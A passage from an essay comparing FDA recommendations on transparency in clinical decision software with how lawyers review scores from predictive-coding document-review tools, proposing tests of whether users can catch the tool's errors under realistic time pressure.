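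If the FDA's recommendations applied to the company lawyer's predictive-coding program, the vendor would describe the training data and validation results as well as showing her a score of 0.38. It might also warn her that the model ignores words such as "our". She would be better able to challenge the score. But the recommendations aren't binding, and the agency says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. A program can therefore qualify without evidence that doctors catch more of its mistakes, which is close to Williams's complaint about the rules for lawyers.

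The medical exemption rewards developers by sparing them device regulation. Vendors of legal software face no comparable approval process, so a legal version would need a different reward. A court might, for example, ask for less disclosure from a party whose tool let its lawyers check sources and change settings, provided that an experiment had shown that they could catch the tool's mistakes. The experiment could resemble the one proposed earlier, which would use fifty relevant emails that the model had scored too low.

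Such a test would have to use realistic working conditions. The FDA doubts that a doctor can independently review a recommendation in an emergency. A court attorney with four minutes for a 55-page file may not have time to open the citations either, even though she isn't facing an emergency.
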